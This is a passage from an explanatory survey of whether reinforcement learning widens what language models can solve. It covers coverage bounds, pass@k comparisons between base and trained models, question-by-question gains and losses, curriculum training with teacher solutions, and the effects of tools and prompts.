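
They count how many answers an algorithm draws and, separately, how many rewards it requests. They prove that in the worst case the number of draws must grow in proportion to C, up to a limit that depends on β and the size of the model. The only exception is an algorithm that requests rewards for a large share of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text.

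In the worst case, there is a single good answer and the base model rarely gives it. An algorithm can draw from the base model until the answer appears, or it can search through the possible settings of the model's parameters, which takes a number of draws exponential in the number of parameters. Some algorithms need a number of rewards that does not depend on C, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. Poor coverage therefore increases the computation needed for learning, even where feedback is plentiful.

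Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of draws grows in proportion to C, as the lower bound requires. It draws many answers from the base model but requests rewards only for pairs of answers that differ in ways it cannot yet score reliably. This reduces the number of human ratings or slow proof checks needed, but not the number of draws.

Exploring token by token can replace the coverage of whole answers with the coverage of single tokens, which is much better. For the solution with five surprising tokens, the relevant ratio falls from 10^10 to 100, which mirrors the gap between the two ceilings. This result also assumes that a next-token model of the right form can represent the optimum. All the proofs concern models in which only a final linear layer changes, so they suggest how a fully trained network would behave but don't guarantee it.

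### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning produces solutions that the base model could not. It compares trained models with their base models by pass@k on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

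The gap widened as training continued. The table gives the percentage of competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved during training with GRPO and no KL penalty.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
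| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained models also solved few new problems. On the 2024 AIME, one of them solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model could also solve 19 of the 20 that a trained model solved. Raising a trained model's temperature recovered only part of the lost coverage, even when its outputs were as random as the base model's.

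Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what current reinforcement learning can achieve, but their results are less uniform than this suggests. On MATH500, all six training algorithms they compared produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). They also argue that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base model, but this analysis used only two problems.

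### What pass@k can and cannot show

A correct answer shows that a problem is within reach at a given budget, but failures only put an upper bound on the chance of success. After 256 independent failures, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 1.2%; after 8,192, below 0.037%. Neither result shows that the chance is zero, and both tests would almost certainly miss the solution with five surprising tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even sampling tokens at random would produce a correct solution.

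Chance also affects which problems count as solved. Suppose the base model and the trained model each answer a question correctly 0.5% of the time. With 256 attempts, each has a 72% chance of at least one success. The question then has a 20% chance of appearing as a gain from training and a 20% chance of appearing as a loss, although the success rate has not changed. Such noise should produce equal numbers of gains and losses, so a large imbalance between them is still informative.

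Lucky guesses could also make a base model appear to have broader ability if its answers vary more. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts and would almost certainly do so within 8,192. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. The results were also similar for code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, though it may explain part of it on AIME.

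Finally, a higher pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the correct answer among the k attempts. Without such a checker, the user benefits more from higher accuracy on one attempt.

### Questions gained and lost

A model's average score can stay the same even if it starts solving some questions and stops solving others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models question by question in the October 2026 revision of their paper, usually with thousands of attempts at each question. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had. Both models solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved 793.

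Losses outnumbered gains for all eight models tested, but not always by a convincing margin. A 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-4 had 16 gains and 23 losses, and an imbalance at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time. Chance does not plausibly explain the imbalance for ProRL-1.5B-v2, but its ratio of 3.6 losses to every gain overstates the asymmetry, because the starting model had already solved three quarters of the questions, leaving fewer to gain than to lose. Training gained 5.7% of the unsolved questions and lost 6.8% of the solved ones.

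The effect of training varied widely between types of puzzle for ProRL-1.5B-v1, the earlier version of the same model. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model solved 96% with one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training made existing solutions far more reliable. On a leg-counting task, the trained model's success rate rose only from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the starting model's rose from 4% to 40%. On larger graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model succeeded 88% of the time with one attempt, while the starting model never succeeded with one or two. Wu and colleagues count this as an expansion, but the starting model's success rate had reached 90% by 4,096 attempts and was still rising.

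The losses must come from the way training approximates the target distribution, not from the target itself. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a 0/1 reward, exact tilting can never lower expected pass@k for independent samples, because it raises the probability of every correct answer. Training, however, adjusts one set of parameters for all questions at once, and its small batches seldom contain the rarer solutions.

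Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions, had a different effect. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
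| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning kept or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. With one attempt, DAPO did better on MATH500, at 85.0% against 78.2%, and on Minerva. The comparison covers one base model and one dataset, but it shows that further training does not always narrow coverage.

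### Why repeated training can go further

Repeating an exact reweighting achieves nothing new, since tilting twice by exp(r/β) is the same as tilting once with β halved. Training is different because it changes parameters that affect all texts. When an update makes one successful solution more likely, it can also raise the probability of related solutions that have never been sampled. The next round draws from the updated model, so p0 no longer limits what sampling can find.

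Suppose easier problems reward each of the five surprising steps separately, and training on them raises the probability of each step from 0.01 to 0.5. The probability of the full solution then rises from one in ten billion to about 3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of ProRL's gains arose similarly, because training made the model better at combining steps it could already perform separately. They also suggest that training taught the model to write answers in the format the checker expected, which would account for some of the gains.

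The KL penalty limits such growth if the reference is always the original model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the optimum can make no text more than 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference. But ProRL periodically resets the reference to a more recent version of the model. After five rounds with resets in between, the limit would be 7.4^5, or about 22,000, times the original probability.

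The model still needs some successes to learn from. GRPO compares the answers in a group, so if they all fail, they get the same reward and the update for that question is zero. Longer training can also undo earlier progress. When Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, its pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% and then fell to 66.7%.

### Teaching at the edge of the model's ability

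Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) tried to supply the missing successes in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their method runs three rounds. In each round, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times to find those it rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model trains on the solutions. GRPO then continues on a set of both reachable and unsolved problems.

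Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B solved 73.6% of problems before training, 55.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 88.0% after the curriculum. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, the curriculum models solved 226. The totals imply that they failed in only 38 cases that the starting models had solved, so chance cannot explain the gain.

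There are reasons for caution. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks and beat the curriculum on two. The starting scores were also strangely low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the 2025 AIME with 256 attempts, whereas a model of the same name solved 20.8% with a single attempt in the earlier power-sampling experiments. This suggests that the output limit, prompt or answer format held the models back. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer properly. The problem counts also do not fully match the reported percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper reports 86.

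The experiment also did not test the teacher's solutions and the choice of problems separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. If the gains are real, they do not contradict the limits on reweighting, because the teacher supplied solutions that the student had not found.

### What extends a model's reach

Larger amounts of teacher-written data can have a stronger effect. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tested. Training on such data gives high probability to steps that the base model would almost never have taken, and a sampler or reinforcement learning can then build on the new model.

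Tools add information while the model is writing. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit product right half the time writes the whole product correctly about once in a thousand attempts. If it can call a calculator, it only has to write the call, and the calculator supplies the digits. Yue and colleagues suggest that training with repeated feedback from an environment could help for a similar reason, since the model would see results it could not have predicted.

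Changing the prompt can make a rare solution likely enough to sample without any training, because p0 is conditioned on the prompt. A hint that raises the probability of each surprising step from 0.01 to 0.5 has the same effect on the five-step solution as the training described above. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of the base models' prompts to keep the comparison fair, so their results may understate what those models can do with a better prompt. Prompts can also bring back texts that a reward was supposed to suppress. A potential that is positive everywhere leaves those texts in the support, and an output that is one in a million under ordinary prompts may be common under a hostile one.
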